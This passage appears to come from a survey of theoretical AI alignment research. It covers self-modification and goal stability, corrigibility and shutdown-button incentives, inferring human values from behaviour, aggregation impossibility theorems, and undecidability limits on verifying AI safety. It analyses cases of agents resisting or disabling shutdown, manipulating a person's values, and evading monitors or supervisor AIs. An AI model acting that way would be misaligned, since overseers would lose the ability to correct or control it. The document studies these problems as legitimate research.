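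An obvious next step is to replace the omniscient reasoner with a logical inductor, but this brings back Garrabrant's second obstacle, that an inductor has no sensible prior for UDT to use. Demski and colleagues would like the agent to use what it has learned by thinking whenever this helps. They illustrate this with a counterfactual mugging in which the agent doesn't know how biased the coin is, and the predictor tosses it a few times as a demonstration. If the predictor considers only what the agent would do after seeing those particular tosses, the agent should use them, and pay the $10 if it puts the probability of heads below 10/11. If the predictor averages over all the tosses the agent might have seen, the agent should ignore them and pay. Nobody has yet found conditions that make an inductor treat its own calculations this way.

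It isn't clear what such an agent "observes" when it thinks. Thinking changes its whole set of beliefs, and a sentence listing all its current probabilities would be far longer than any sentence it has assigned a probability to. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified inductor that can handle these long sentences, but Demski and colleagues only conjecture that it will lead to a better theorem.

*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* tries to weaken the assumption directly. If the robot's faith falls short by ε, the rest of the proof does not enlarge that error, so the robot never prefers soldering by more than ε. In the motorway example, ε is 0.5. The paper then uses the theory of bounded inductive rationality to argue that the average shortfall approaches zero as the agent repeats its decisions.

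This is progress, but the argument needs substantial extra assumptions. Either the agent's choices in different situations must meet further conditions on how they relate to each other, or the agent must be required to explore. Everitt and colleagues pointed out that exploration usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may rewrite itself to stop exploring. We would therefore also need a guarantee that the agent keeps exploring. An average that approaches zero also allows occasional mistakes, and a single permanent rewrite might do lasting damage. Demski and colleagues suspect that any realistic theorem will have to limit permanent changes, because a learning agent never sees all their consequences.

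Another unrealistic assumption is that self-modification always works and that the agent knows exactly which actions cause it. A second paper, *Communication & Trust*, changes this. In *understanding trust project update*, Demski describes it as an incremental improvement in which the agent thinks every action has some chance of disrupting its computation. This suits an embedded agent better, since a robot can damage its own computer by tripping over a cable.

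### Agents that would rather be different

Tiling can also be used to test a decision theory. If an agent following the theory would choose to replace it with another, the theory is in some sense inconsistent. Causal decision theory (CDT) fails this test in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent that can rewrite its code before the prediction is made will make itself take only the closed box, which means it no longer follows CDT.

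Soares and Fallenstein argued in 2015 that an agent using causal decision theory (CDT) would not keep improving itself until it reached a good decision rule. In their *retro blackmail* problem, a researcher inspects the agent's original code to work out whether the agent would give in to blackmail. The agent could now rewrite itself to refuse all such demands. But the researcher is reasoning about the original code, and by CDT's standards nothing the agent does now can affect what that code would do. The agent therefore sees no benefit in the rewrite, doesn't make it, and pays the blackmailer. Soares and Fallenstein found that evidential decision theory (EDT) is unstable for similar reasons.

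Goals can be unstable even under a good decision rule. Wei Dai's list of puzzles in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* begins with *indexical values*, which refer to "me", "here" or "now". One example is the two copies who would each press a button at the other's expense. Another is an agent that always values today's reward twice as much as the same reward on any later day. On Monday it prefers a reward of 3 on Wednesday to a reward of 2 on Tuesday, because both days are in the future and count equally. On Tuesday, the 2 counts as 4, so the agent takes it. On Monday, the agent would therefore like to rewrite itself so that it waits for the 3.

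If it does, its Monday preferences become permanent and it stops favouring whatever day it is. The agents in Everitt and colleagues' theorem don't have this problem. They discount a reward by the same factor for each step of delay, so two future rewards keep the same relative value as they get closer. People's preferences don't seem to work this way, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that an agent that shares them will keep its goals.

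### Goals about things that turn out not to exist

An agent that wants to keep its goal may find that the goal no longer means anything after its model of the world changes. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent that believes in classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, so it can't use the goal to judge which states of the world are better.

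AIXI never has such a crisis, because it maximizes only the reward signal it receives, and that signal remains part of every model it considers. The agents in Everitt and colleagues' theorem avoid it in a similar way, since their utility functions rate sequences of actions and observations. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because people build an agent to change the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate a signal that only stands in for those changes.

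He instead proposes translating between the models. He looks for a map from the new model's states to the old model's, and another map back, that let each model predict the other's behaviour as accurately as possible. The agent can then evaluate a state in the new model by translating it into the old one and applying the original goal.

De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can tell only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, and divided the new corridor's middle position about equally between the old corridor's two inner positions. The translated goal was to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor,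 as most people would expect.

A different goal would have caused more trouble. If the agent had wanted to stand in the second position from the left, the translation would have given full value to the new second position and about half to the middle one. That may be sensible, but the original goal doesn't determine it. The problem seems ill-posed in such cases, and a designer has to decide what the goal should have meant.

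De Blanc called his method ad hoc, and it isn't practical for large models. Demski still hopes for a theory that deals directly with such changes of concepts, and bases much of that hope on Eisenstat's recent work.

### Keeping a goal and accepting correction

Designers make mistakes, so they may not want an agent's goals to be stable. Everitt and colleagues note that if designers give a realistic agent the wrong utility function and later try to change it, the agent will resist. It judges the change by its current utility function, as it did the chess command. For the same reason, if the designers intended the utility function to change as the agent learned, the agent would rather stop learning.

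Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein, Stuart Armstrong and Eliezer Yudkowsky studied this conflict in *Corrigibility* (2015), using the example of a shutdown button. The agent should shut down when someone presses the button, and so should any successors it builds. The agent should not prevent people from pressing the button or cause them to press it. It should otherwise do its job.

Suppose that running normally is worth 10 to the agent and shutting down after someone presses the shutdown button is worth 1. The agent will then give up almost 9 units of value to stop people from pressing the button. If shutting down is worth 20 instead, it will press the button itself. Armstrong's *utility indifference* method adds exactly enough to the value of shutting down to make the two outcomes equal. In the first case it adds 9, so the agent no longer cares whether anyone presses the button. But the agent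 also doesn't care whether the button works, so it will disconnect the cable if that makes its normal work slightly more efficient. The 2015 paper did not find a method that met all its requirements.

Three theorems in Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) suggest that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button, even when they must give up something they value to do so. For example, suppose a delivery robot prefers 11 deliveries to 10 and 10 to 9, and is indifferent between shutting down now and making 10 deliveries. It must then prefer 11 deliveries to shutting down, and shutting down to 9 deliveries. So it will resist the button when it expects to make 11 deliveries, want someone to press it when it expects to make 9, and be neutral only when it expects to make 10.

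This argument assumes that the robot's preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or is so evenly indifferent that a small improvement to either would make it prefer that one. Thornley has proposed dropping this assumption. The robot would still prefer 11 deliveries to 10, but it would have no preference between shutting down and making any number of deliveries, and adding a delivery would not change that. Researchers disagree about whether an agent that can rewrite itself would keep these gaps in its preferences or find it advantageous to fill them.

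Demski and colleagues describe corrigibility as a case of trust in which the agent has to trust people. An agent trusts its later self because the two share a goal, but its operators may want something else. An agent whose permanent goal was to do what its operators want could still welcome correction about what that goal requires, but its designers would first have to define what the operators want.

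### Conditional, impossible and unknown guarantees

No goal is safe in every environment. If a donor offers to plant trees on the condition that an agent stops caring about them, an agent that wants more trees has a reason to accept, and a similar offer could tempt an agent with almost any goal. Thornley's theorems rule out some combinations of usefulness, ordinary preferences and neutrality about a shutdown button. The theorems that guarantee stability all depend on conditions. A realistic agent keeps its goal if it predicts and chooses perfectly, and an agent that follows updateless decision theory (UDT) doesn't modify itself if the world is fair and its own decisions don't conflict.

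No one knows whether any comparable guarantee holds for an agent with limited computing power that must learn about the world, mathematics and itself, or for existing AI systems. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the theorems as results about idealized agents. It cites experiments in which measures of alignment shifted over a short series of updates, and leaves open what happens when systems based on language models revise their own methods of improvement many times.

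Guaranteeing that an agent's goals never change would not be enough. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes how a system that uses a measurable proxy to choose its own modifications can get worse at its true objective even though its goals stay the same.

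## Can human values be read from behaviour or combined into one goal?

An agent can try to learn what its operators want by watching them. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a *reward function* from a person's choices. This function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person values it. Most of these methods assume that people make only random mistakes, so when people make the same mistake repeatedly, the methods treat the result as something they wanted.

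A more careful method would learn a person's values and mistakes together. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone isn't enough to separate the two. They describe a person as a pair (p, R), where R is the person's reward function and p is a *planner*, which turns any reward function into a policy covering every situation. The planner includes the person's good sense, biases and lapses. An observer sees only the policy, p(R), and for any R there is a planner that produces that policy. For example, one planner ignores R and always outputs that policy.

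Suppose Nora drinks coffee in the morning, tea in the afternoon, and coffee again late at night, and then sleeps badly. At least five explanations fit her behaviour.

| Explanation | Drinks she values more (morning, afternoon, night) | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Coffee, tea, tea | Takes the drink she values more by day and the other one at night |
| Sensible, reversed | Tea, coffee, coffee | Takes the drink she values less by day and the other one at night |
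| Always right | Coffee, tea, coffee | Always takes the drink she values more |
| Always wrong | Tea, coffee, tea | Always takes the drink she values less |
| Indifferent | None | Follows a fixed routine |

Most people would pick the first explanation, in which the late coffee is a lapse. A helper who believed the second would bring Nora the wrong drink every time. But all five explanations predict the same behaviour, so more observation can't show which is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume the observer already knows Nora's whole policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Asking her doesn't settle it either, because her answer is also behaviour that has to be interpreted. If she is bad enough at getting what she wants, she may also say the opposite of what she means.

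### Why the simplest explanation doesn't single out the right one

Scientists also face many theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest, a principle called Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by the length of the shortest program that outputs the pair.

A very short program can produce the policy from any pair by applying the planner to the reward function, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. The last three explanations in the table need only the policy and a few extra lines, so they are always close to the simplest possible. For example, "always right" gives a value of 1 to whatever Nora does and 0 to everything else, then picks the highest value. The reversed explanation adds two minus signs to the sensible one, one for the values and one for the planner, so it is about as simple.

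Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the silly ones, because it has to specify which choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person would have to include many facts like this.

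Critics reply that the same reasoning would count against physics. A "law" that lists every event in history also fits all the data, but physicists don't give up on simplicity because of it. The sensible explanation could be long and still be the shortest way to generate Nora's behaviour, particularly if something like values and planning produces it. That seems a fair criticism of the conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann argued for but did not prove. It does less to rule out the reversed explanation. Two minus signs add very little length, and a change of programming language can alter the lengths by more than that, so an observer who prefers short explanations would still have to take the reversed one seriously.

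### Where the extra assumptions come from

People work out what others want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. Adding these assumptions narrows the choice of explanations. If we assume that people usually take what they value more, we can reject "reversed" and "always wrong". That assumption alone favours "always right", which implies that Nora wants the late coffee. If we also assume that people who complain about a result didn't want it, the sensible explanation becomes the best one. But we can't justify either assumption from what she drinks.

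More technical conditions work less well. One suggested condition, that the values and the planner should be about equally complex, excludes the last three explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that one can mix these explanations, using one in some situations and another in the rest, until the complexity is balanced.

Examining the person's thought process might help. In one of their examples, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and have calculated that her cards are probably better, or she may want to flatter him by losing and have taken his confidence as a sign that he will win. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If we could read Alice's thought process as a program, we could check whether it estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But we would first have to know which parts of her brain represent the cards and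 which represent Bob, and that requires further assumptions.

In the forum post *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Armstrong suggests that the shared assumptions come from empathy, which evolved along with the goals it helps people recognize. "Thor is angry" once seemed a simple explanation of lightning because people already had the mental equipment for understanding anger, even though anger is far more complicated than electromagnetism. An AI without that equipment could predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational. Armstrong says this conclusion would not be wrong, because a person's preferences are an interpretation of that person and not a fact about the world.

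Someone who rejects that last claim can still accept that an AI needs the assumptions. Designers could try to teach it the assumptions people share, but people disagree about others. Armstrong and Mindermann cite studies in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Values therefore can't be found from behaviour and simplicity alone. Adding assumptions may make the problem solvable, but where people's assumptions differ, somebody has to choose between them.

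### Combining the values of many people

Even if an agent knew everyone's values exactly, it would still have to combine them. The three friends who couldn't rank three restaurants by majority had met a special case of a theorem that Kenneth Arrow first published in 1950. In its usual form, the theorem is about rules that turn people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking, whatever the individual rankings are. No such rule meets all of these conditions:

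- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Majority voting meets all three conditions but doesn't always produce a ranking. Briggs's result about future selves applies similar reasoning to one person's decision. To avoid Arrow's theorem, people usually drop the second condition or ask people for more than rankings. The friends could score each restaurant out of ten and add up the scores, but they would have to assume that an eight from Ann means as much as an eight from Bo.

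*Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) suggests that AI systems might avoid Arrow's theorem, partly because they may be able to compare different people's preferences. Eckersley was more concerned about *population ethics*, the part of moral philosophy that compares outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Software that helps a hospital divide its budget between fertility treatment and other care already makes such comparisons, if only implicitly.

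The simplest theorem Eckersley discusses is due to the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. It shows that no ranking of populations can meet four conditions, which are roughly these:

- **Quality.** Some population of people with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, whose lives are barely worth living.
- **Dominance addition.** Making everyone better off and adding people whose lives are worth living doesn't make things worse.
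- **Inequality aversion.** If a few people are very well off and enough others are badly off, it is at least as good for the same number of people all to be slightly better off than the badly off group.
- **Egalitarian dominance.** If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than anyone in the second, the first is better.

In an example that shows the conflict, the excellent population is a million people at welfare level 100, and lives at levels 1 to 3 are barely worth living.

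1. Raise the million to 101 and add a huge number of people at level 1. By dominance addition, this is at least as good as the original population.
2. Put all these people at level 2. If the added group is large enough, inequality aversion makes this at least as good as step 1.
3. Put them all at level 3. By egalitarian dominance, this is better than step 2, and so better than the original million.
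4. By quality, the original million are at least as good as the population in step 3, which contradicts step 3.

The theorem assumes that welfare levels can be compared between people, and that the ranking is consistent and covers every pair of populations. Maximizing total welfare means dropping the quality condition, which some philosophers defend. Maximizing average welfare means dropping dominance addition, and it leads to a worse problem. Adding a million people at level 90 to the original million lowers the average from 100 to 95, while adding one tortured person at level −100 hardly changes it, so maximizing the average would mean adding the tortured person.

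Eckersley thought it would be irresponsible to build any of these answers into an AI while people disagree so much about them. Training the system on human judgements doesn't avoid the choice, because those judgements can form the same cycle, and a system that ends up with a complete ranking has to break the cycle somewhere. A fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare isn't much better, since a rate that seems balanced today could make the average irrelevant if the population grew enormously.

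Eckersley instead dropped the requirement that the ranking cover every pair, as Thornley did for the shutdown button. The agent then has to leave at least two of the four comparisons undecided, because if it left only the one in step 4 undecided, the other three would still imply that the population in step 3 is better than the original million.

The agent could also assign probabilities to complete rankings. Every ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating each condition add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 25% or more. Eckersley proved more generally that for a circle of n steps, at least one probability of violation is 1/n or higher.

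This approach avoids the contradiction but doesn't tell the agent what to do when no action is clearly best. The agent could wait, ask a person or choose at random, but Eckersley acknowledged that none of these is ideal. Averaging each outcome's value over all the rankings would give the agent a complete ranking again. One rule Eckersley suggested is to take the action most likely to be best if it leads by a wide enough margin, and otherwise to ask a person. Eckersley also conjectured that powerful agents with uncertain goals would be less inclined to disempower people.

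### Values that change while someone is measuring them

Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient*, argues that human values don't provide a fixed target. People have to decide whose values count and whether to aim at instructions, intentions or something broader. They then have to find out what those values are and predict the consequences of actions. Values also change, as views about gender and acceptable speech have within a few decades.

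Großmann objects to judging a system by how things turn out. Suppose an AI had invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. If transformers later did great harm, people could call the AI misaligned in hindsight, although it did what everyone wanted at the time. Großmann would rather set the target in advance, similar to how negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted. But that means choosing a target from values that conflict and change.

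AI systems may also change the values by which people judge them, which Großmann calls *performative target shift*. For example, people who deal with AI agents every day may gradually become more willing to let them make decisions. If we judge a system by the values people end up with, it can succeed by changing those values, as the hedonistic chess agent did by rewriting its own goal. Judging it only by the values people have now may give it a reason to stop them from changing their minds.

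Armstrong and Mindermann show how a system could manipulate someone into having new values even if it thinks those values probably don't count. Suppose leaving a woman alone is worth 10 by her present values. Manipulating her is worth 9.5 by those values and 100 by the new values it would give her. If the system thinks there is a 5% chance that the new values are the ones that count, manipulation is worth 0.95 × 9.5 + 0.05 × 100, or about 14. This is more than 10, so the system manipulates her. Designers could forbid manipulation, but they would need to define it in a way that still allows people to learn and be persuaded.

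### Agreeing on a process instead

People who disagree about values may still agree on a fair way to make decisions. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argued that the main task is to find principles that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover the true ones. Gabriel and Keeling (2025), in *A Matter of Principle?*, build on this by proposing to align AI with principles produced by fair processes. They reject both the user's intentions and the common formula "helpful, honest and harmless" as targets, because these give too little guidance when several parties are involved and don't justify the system's behaviour to the people it affects. For example, even if a program screens tenants exactly as a landlord intends, its decisions still need to be justified to the applicants.

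One possible process is John Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, which *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* describes as a way to choose principles for AI. People choose without knowing what position they will have in society, so they can't favour themselves. Someone who might be either the landlord or an applicant has a reason to consider both.

Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming that one set of values is correct, but argues that it only replaces the problem of finding the right values with the problem of defining a fair process. That is true, but the new problem may be easier. The three friends can't agree on how to rank the restaurants, yet they might all accept drawing lots for tonight's. A process also doesn't have to rank every possible outcome, so the theorems of Arrow and Arrhenius don't automatically rule it out. People can also repeat it when their values change.

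The proposal has more trouble with population ethics. People who will exist only if we make a certain choice can't take part in making it, and it isn't clear whether those behind the veil should assume that they will exist. Existing people may not have an equal say either. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) points out that companies and regulators know far more about AI systems than the people affected by them, who often can't inspect a system or challenge its decisions. Repeating the process doesn't help much if an AI has already influenced what the participants want.

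*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* proposes relying less on public input to training and more on holding AI accountable to the people it makes decisions about. People generally accept that unelected public health officials make controversial decisions, because the officials answer to elected bodies and have to give reasons that others can contest. An AI system under similar oversight wouldn't need a final list of human values, but people would need to understand its reasons and still be able to overrule it.

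## Do undecidability theorems show that safe AI is impossible?

People can overrule an AI system only if they notice a problem in time. If a system could do irreversible harm, they would want to know it was safe before switching it on. Several papers argue that no general method could determine whether a system is safe.

The argument starts from Rice's theorem. If some programs have a behavioural property and others don't, no program can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Safety looks like such a property, because it concerns what a system does and not how its code is written. So no program can correctly sort all AI systems into safe and unsafe. Faster computers would not help, and neither would a cleverer AI checker, since it would also be a program.

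### A checker for harm

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) gives a version of the argument that needs only the halting problem. It describes a hypothetical containment system with two parts. The first, called Harm, determines whether running a program on a given input, which may include the state of the whole world, would harm people. The second blocks the program if so and otherwise lets it run.

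Harm can't always be right, for the same reason that Rice's theorem holds. For any program T, someone could write a program that runs T in isolation and then harms people if T stops. To judge every such program correctly, Harm would have to solve the halting problem.

The proof shows that every checker fails on some programs, but an advanced AI system might not be one of them. Alfonseca and colleagues therefore assume that a superintelligent machine must be able to run any program on any input. They accept that engineers can prove the correctness of restricted kinds of software, such as train-scheduling systems, but they think a machine meant to help with epidemics, poverty and climate change can't be restricted in this way. They conclude that, at best, people will have to accept some rate of error when judging whether a machine is harmful, though the rate could be very small.

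Brcic and Yampolskiy likewise treat the impossibility of containing or verifying an AI system as a consequence of Rice's theorem, but they conclude only that such results "deny 100%-guarantees for security". They are also cautious about an earlier proof by Yampolskiy that people can't stay in control of a superior intelligence. That proof covers only systems that take every order literally, and it relies on paradoxical orders, such as an order to disobey. They point out that it would equally show that nobody can control another person, or even themselves.

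### The builder chooses the program

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge replied that nobody needs to check every program. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives an example of a program that can be proved safe, one that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops. No method can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras's theorem. Similarly, engineers have proved that particular operating systems work as specified, although no method could do this for all software.

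A builder can also write a program in a way that makes a proof about it easy to find. If a verifier returns "don't know", the builder can change the design and try again. The verifier will fail to prove that some safe programs are safe, but a builder who needs only one safe program doesn't need those.

Checking a single program can still be very hard. Alfonseca and colleagues discuss the *busy beaver* contest, which asks how many symbols a simple machine with a given number of states can write before it halts. No method can answer this for every number of states. When they wrote, nobody had answered it for five states, because nobody had managed to analyze about 40 of these tiny machines. In 2024 an online collaboration settled the five-state case with a computer-checked proof, decades after the winning machine was found. An AI system is vastly larger than these machines, but unlike them,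 it could be designed to be easy to understand.

CSER also rejects the assumption that a superintelligent machine would have to run arbitrary programs. A person with pencil and paper could carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing the calculations they do, and engineers could build an AI system that is more predictable than a person. That seems right, but a builder can prove useful properties even of a system that does run arbitrary programs.

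### A proof about an arbitrary program

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, describe a program that looks at a picture and outputs its confidence that the picture shows a cat. The number should be between 0 and 1, but training alone doesn't ensure this. An engineer can add a final step that clips the output. The same step works for any program p that outputs numbers:

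1. Run p on the input.
2. If p outputs a number below 0, output 0. If it outputs a number above 1, output 1. Otherwise, output p's number unchanged.

The clipped program never outputs a number outside the range. The proof uses only the second step, so it holds even if nobody can work out anything else about p, including whether it ever produces an output.

This is consistent with Rice's theorem, which implies that no checker can decide for every program whether its outputs stay between 0 and 1. A simple checker can still accept any program that ends with the clipping step and return "unknown" for the rest. It will return "unknown" for a program that always outputs 0.5 but has no clipping step. The builder can add that step without changing the program's outputs, and the checker will then accept it. The same fix works for every program that stays within the range, so although the checker misses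 many of them, it doesn't prevent anyone from building a program with the same outputs.

*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's theorems to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. However, a program that clips its output to a fixed range can be unpredictable in almost every other respect and still never produce an output outside that range.

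### Why a proved bound is not safety

Suppose the clipped number sets how far the gates open on the dam from earlier, from 0 for closed to 1 for fully open. The proof guarantees that the controller never sends a meaningless command, but the controller could still open the gates fully during a flood and submerge the valley. Capping the number at 0.3 might prevent that, but then the water might spill over the top of the dam. The right setting depends on the rain, the state of the dam and who is downstream. To prove that the controller never causes a disaster, its builder would have to describe all of this mathematically, and the proof might not hold for the real dam if the description were wrong or incomplete.

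The bound is even weaker if people read the output as a message. A number between 0 and 1 can have any number of digits, and those digits can encode any text, including instructions for making a weapon.

Melo and colleagues propose a more general filter. A *judge function* checks each input and output, and the filter replaces any output the judge rejects with a harmless dummy output that the judge accepts. If the original program and the judge always finish, it is easy to prove that the filtered system never gives an output the judge would reject. But they say the main practical difficulty is defining the judge. It would have to identify which outputs lead to harm once people act on them, and several outputs that are harmless separately might be harmful together.

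Even with a perfect solution to the halting problem, nobody would know how to write a program that judges harm, because the necessary knowledge of the world and agreement about what counts as harm would still be missing. CSER similarly argues that computability theory does not prevent people from predicting what a particular program will do, but that complex programs can still have unintended consequences, which it considers a great potential source of risk.

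### Neural networks and finite tests

Rice's theorem doesn't strictly apply to today's language models, because a model with a fixed context window and limited numerical precision can't run every possible program (Agarwal, 2026, *No Certificate for Alignment*). Agarwal argues that two other barriers remain.

Checking even simple properties of neural networks is NP-hard, so if P does not equal NP, no method can settle every case quickly.

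The other barrier is that testing can fail to distinguish an aligned system from a misaligned one. Agarwal considers a system that takes a number between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the number is above some threshold, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if it outputs 1 for at least 95% of the range. A system with a threshold of 0.04 is aligned and one with a threshold of 0.06 isn't, but they differ only on inputs between those two numbers. A tester who tries no input in that gap can't tell them apart. More tests can shrink the gaps between tested inputs, but a finite number of tests always leaves some.

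Agarwal concludes that no verifier can be sound (it never approves a misaligned system), complete (it approves every aligned one) and fast at once. A verifier can have any two of these properties. For example, a method that calculates bounds on a network's output can be fast and sound if it can answer "inconclusive". Agarwal trained a small network to output at least 0.5 whenever both inputs were between 0.5 and 1. The bounding method certified this for areas covering up to 49% of that region, but was inconclusive for areas covering 64% or more.

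The barrier about tests is narrower than Agarwal suggests, because the proof assumes that the verifier learns about the system only by trying inputs. Someone who can read the threshold system's code can compare the threshold with 0.05. The bounding method also uses the network's internal numbers, so it can cover infinitely many inputs with one finite calculation. But the barrier still applies to testing, and Agarwal notes that current evaluations of alignment rely on tests and scores and give no guarantee beyond them.

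In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) argues that verifying safety remains intractable in the worst case even if people tolerate a small amount of error. Yao also argues that making machine learning safe is a contradictory goal. People use machine learning because they can't list all the rules a system should follow, but to teach it safety they would need examples that only such a list could supply. This second argument goes too far, since a builder can impose a few strict limits, like the clipping step, without listing everything else the system should do.

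Großmann uses several of these results to support a second claim, that alignment can't be solved even if people agree on a target. Verification is subject to the limits on computation. To show that monitoring can also fail, Großmann cites a proof that, for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, and experiments in which monitoring became less reliable when AI agents had information about it. Because training uses a finite number of examples, a system may learn a goal that matches the intended one only in the situations it was trained on.

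Großmann acknowledges that the results about verification concern the worst case and that narrow alignment problems may be solvable. Großmann is therefore claiming that nobody can generally guarantee alignment in open-ended use, which is much easier to defend than the claim that safe AI is impossible. The lack of a guarantee matters most for systems that people use constantly. A system that handles a billion requests a day and fails once in a million requests fails a thousand times a day. But some of Großmann's evidence concerns weaknesses of current methods, which better methods might not share.

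### Machines that always stop

Melo and colleagues accept that no method can verify every possible AI system. They conclude that people should instead build systems from components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only in ways that preserve it. They would also require every system to halt.

An ordinary neural network performs a fixed number of calculations for each input, so it always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, someone could in principle run the judge on all $2^L$ of them. But an AI agent may run a network in a loop until some condition is met, so it might never halt. Melo and colleagues suggest adding a counter that forces the agent into a final state after a set number of steps, or a penalty for running that eventually outweighs any reward. They stress that these measures would make alignment decidable but wouldn't make the system aligned.

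Even for programs that halt on every input, no general method can decide whether a program ever produces a given output. For any program p, consider a second program that takes a number n, runs p for n steps, and outputs 0 if p has stopped by then and 1 if it hasn't. The second program always halts, but deciding whether it ever outputs 0 requires deciding whether p ever stops. A counter that limits an agent's whole lifetime makes the question decidable, because the agent can then read only a limited amount of input, which leaves finitely many cases. There may still be too many to check, since an input of 1,000 bits has more possible values than there are atoms in the observable universe.

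Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, replies with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. The theorem is about first-order logic, a language for describing objects and the relations between them. A sentence in this language, such as "every computer is connected to another computer", can be true of some networks and false of others. *Trakhtenbrot's theorem* is that no program can list exactly the sentences that are true of every finite collection of objects.

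The proof again uses the halting problem. For any program M, one can write a sentence that describes a complete run of M, with a starting position, steps that follow M's rules, and a final step at which M stops. Some finite collection of objects fits this description exactly when M halts. So the sentence "nothing fits this description" is true of every finite collection exactly when M runs forever. If a machine could list all the true sentences of this kind, we could solve the halting problem by running M while watching the list, because either M would stop or its sentence would appear.

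Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can check any one finite machine. But an AI system that modifies itself may end up in a different configuration, so a guarantee would have to cover every finite configuration. By Trakhtenbrot's theorem, no algorithm can decide such questions in general. Gumbau Mezquita adds that checking even one finite machine can take impractically long. Chess, for example, has roughly $10^{44}$ positions.

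Melo and colleagues rightly concede the point about speed. The argument from Trakhtenbrot's theorem has the same weakness as the one from Rice's theorem. It rules out a method that works for every sentence, but people can still prove particular sentences about all finite configurations. The proof about clipping, for example, holds on a computer of any size. An agent with a fixed lifetime and a fixed amount of memory also can't reach every finite configuration.

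### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's main new result is about self-modification, where a fixed rule turns each version of a system's code into the next. Under certain conditions, no program can decide for every version whether the next rewrite will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status. One condition is that the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. Another is that the new version's behaviour depends only on the old version's behaviour, not on how the old code is written.

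Gumbau Mezquita concludes from this that people can certify that a system will stay safe only if its behaviour has stopped changing, and that such a system is no longer general.

A system can escape the dichotomy by accepting only changes that provably keep a property. It may propose any rewrite, but a fixed checker installs the rewrite only if it comes with a valid proof that the new version has the property. If the first version has the property and the proof system is sound, every later version has it too. The theorem doesn't apply because no update removes the property. For example, a program could forever keep rewriting everything except the step that clips its outputs to between 0 and 1. Its behaviour might never settle, but its outputs would always stay in that range.

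Gumbau Mezquita partly concedes this, saying that the theorem doesn't apply to a system restricted to a small set of permitted changes, but that such a system loses some of its capacity to improve itself. Requiring a proof for each change also means that the system must wait for the checker and give up safe changes whose proofs are too complex. Gumbau Mezquita further objects that there is no general guarantee that the repeated checks will be correct. That objection doesn't seem to apply to a checker that only examines finished proofs, because this is a mechanical task, unlike deciding whether a proof exists. The Löbian obstacle would return only if the system tried to replace the checker itself.

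If the dichotomy counts every system with a fixed checker as narrow, its conclusion depends largely on the definition of "general." Gumbau Mezquita defines a general system as one capable of open-ended self-modification, so a system could do every intellectual task that people can do and still count as narrow because it never changes its checker. People can't rewrite their brains at will either, and nobody calls human intelligence narrow for that reason.

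The paper makes a stronger case against relying on repeated tests. At each stage t, testers could try the inputs from 0 to t, and the system at that stage could answer all of these correctly and every larger input wrongly. It would then pass every test without ever being safe. Gumbau Mezquita grants that whether any actual system behaves like this is an empirical question.

Gumbau Mezquita argues that using one AI system to supervise another doesn't help. A supervisor weaker than the system it watches can see only part of that system's behaviour, so the system can misbehave undetected. A supervisor strong enough to understand everything the system might do would itself be a general AI that rewrites its own code, and nobody could certify that it would stay reliable. Each further AI added to supervise the last would have the same problem.

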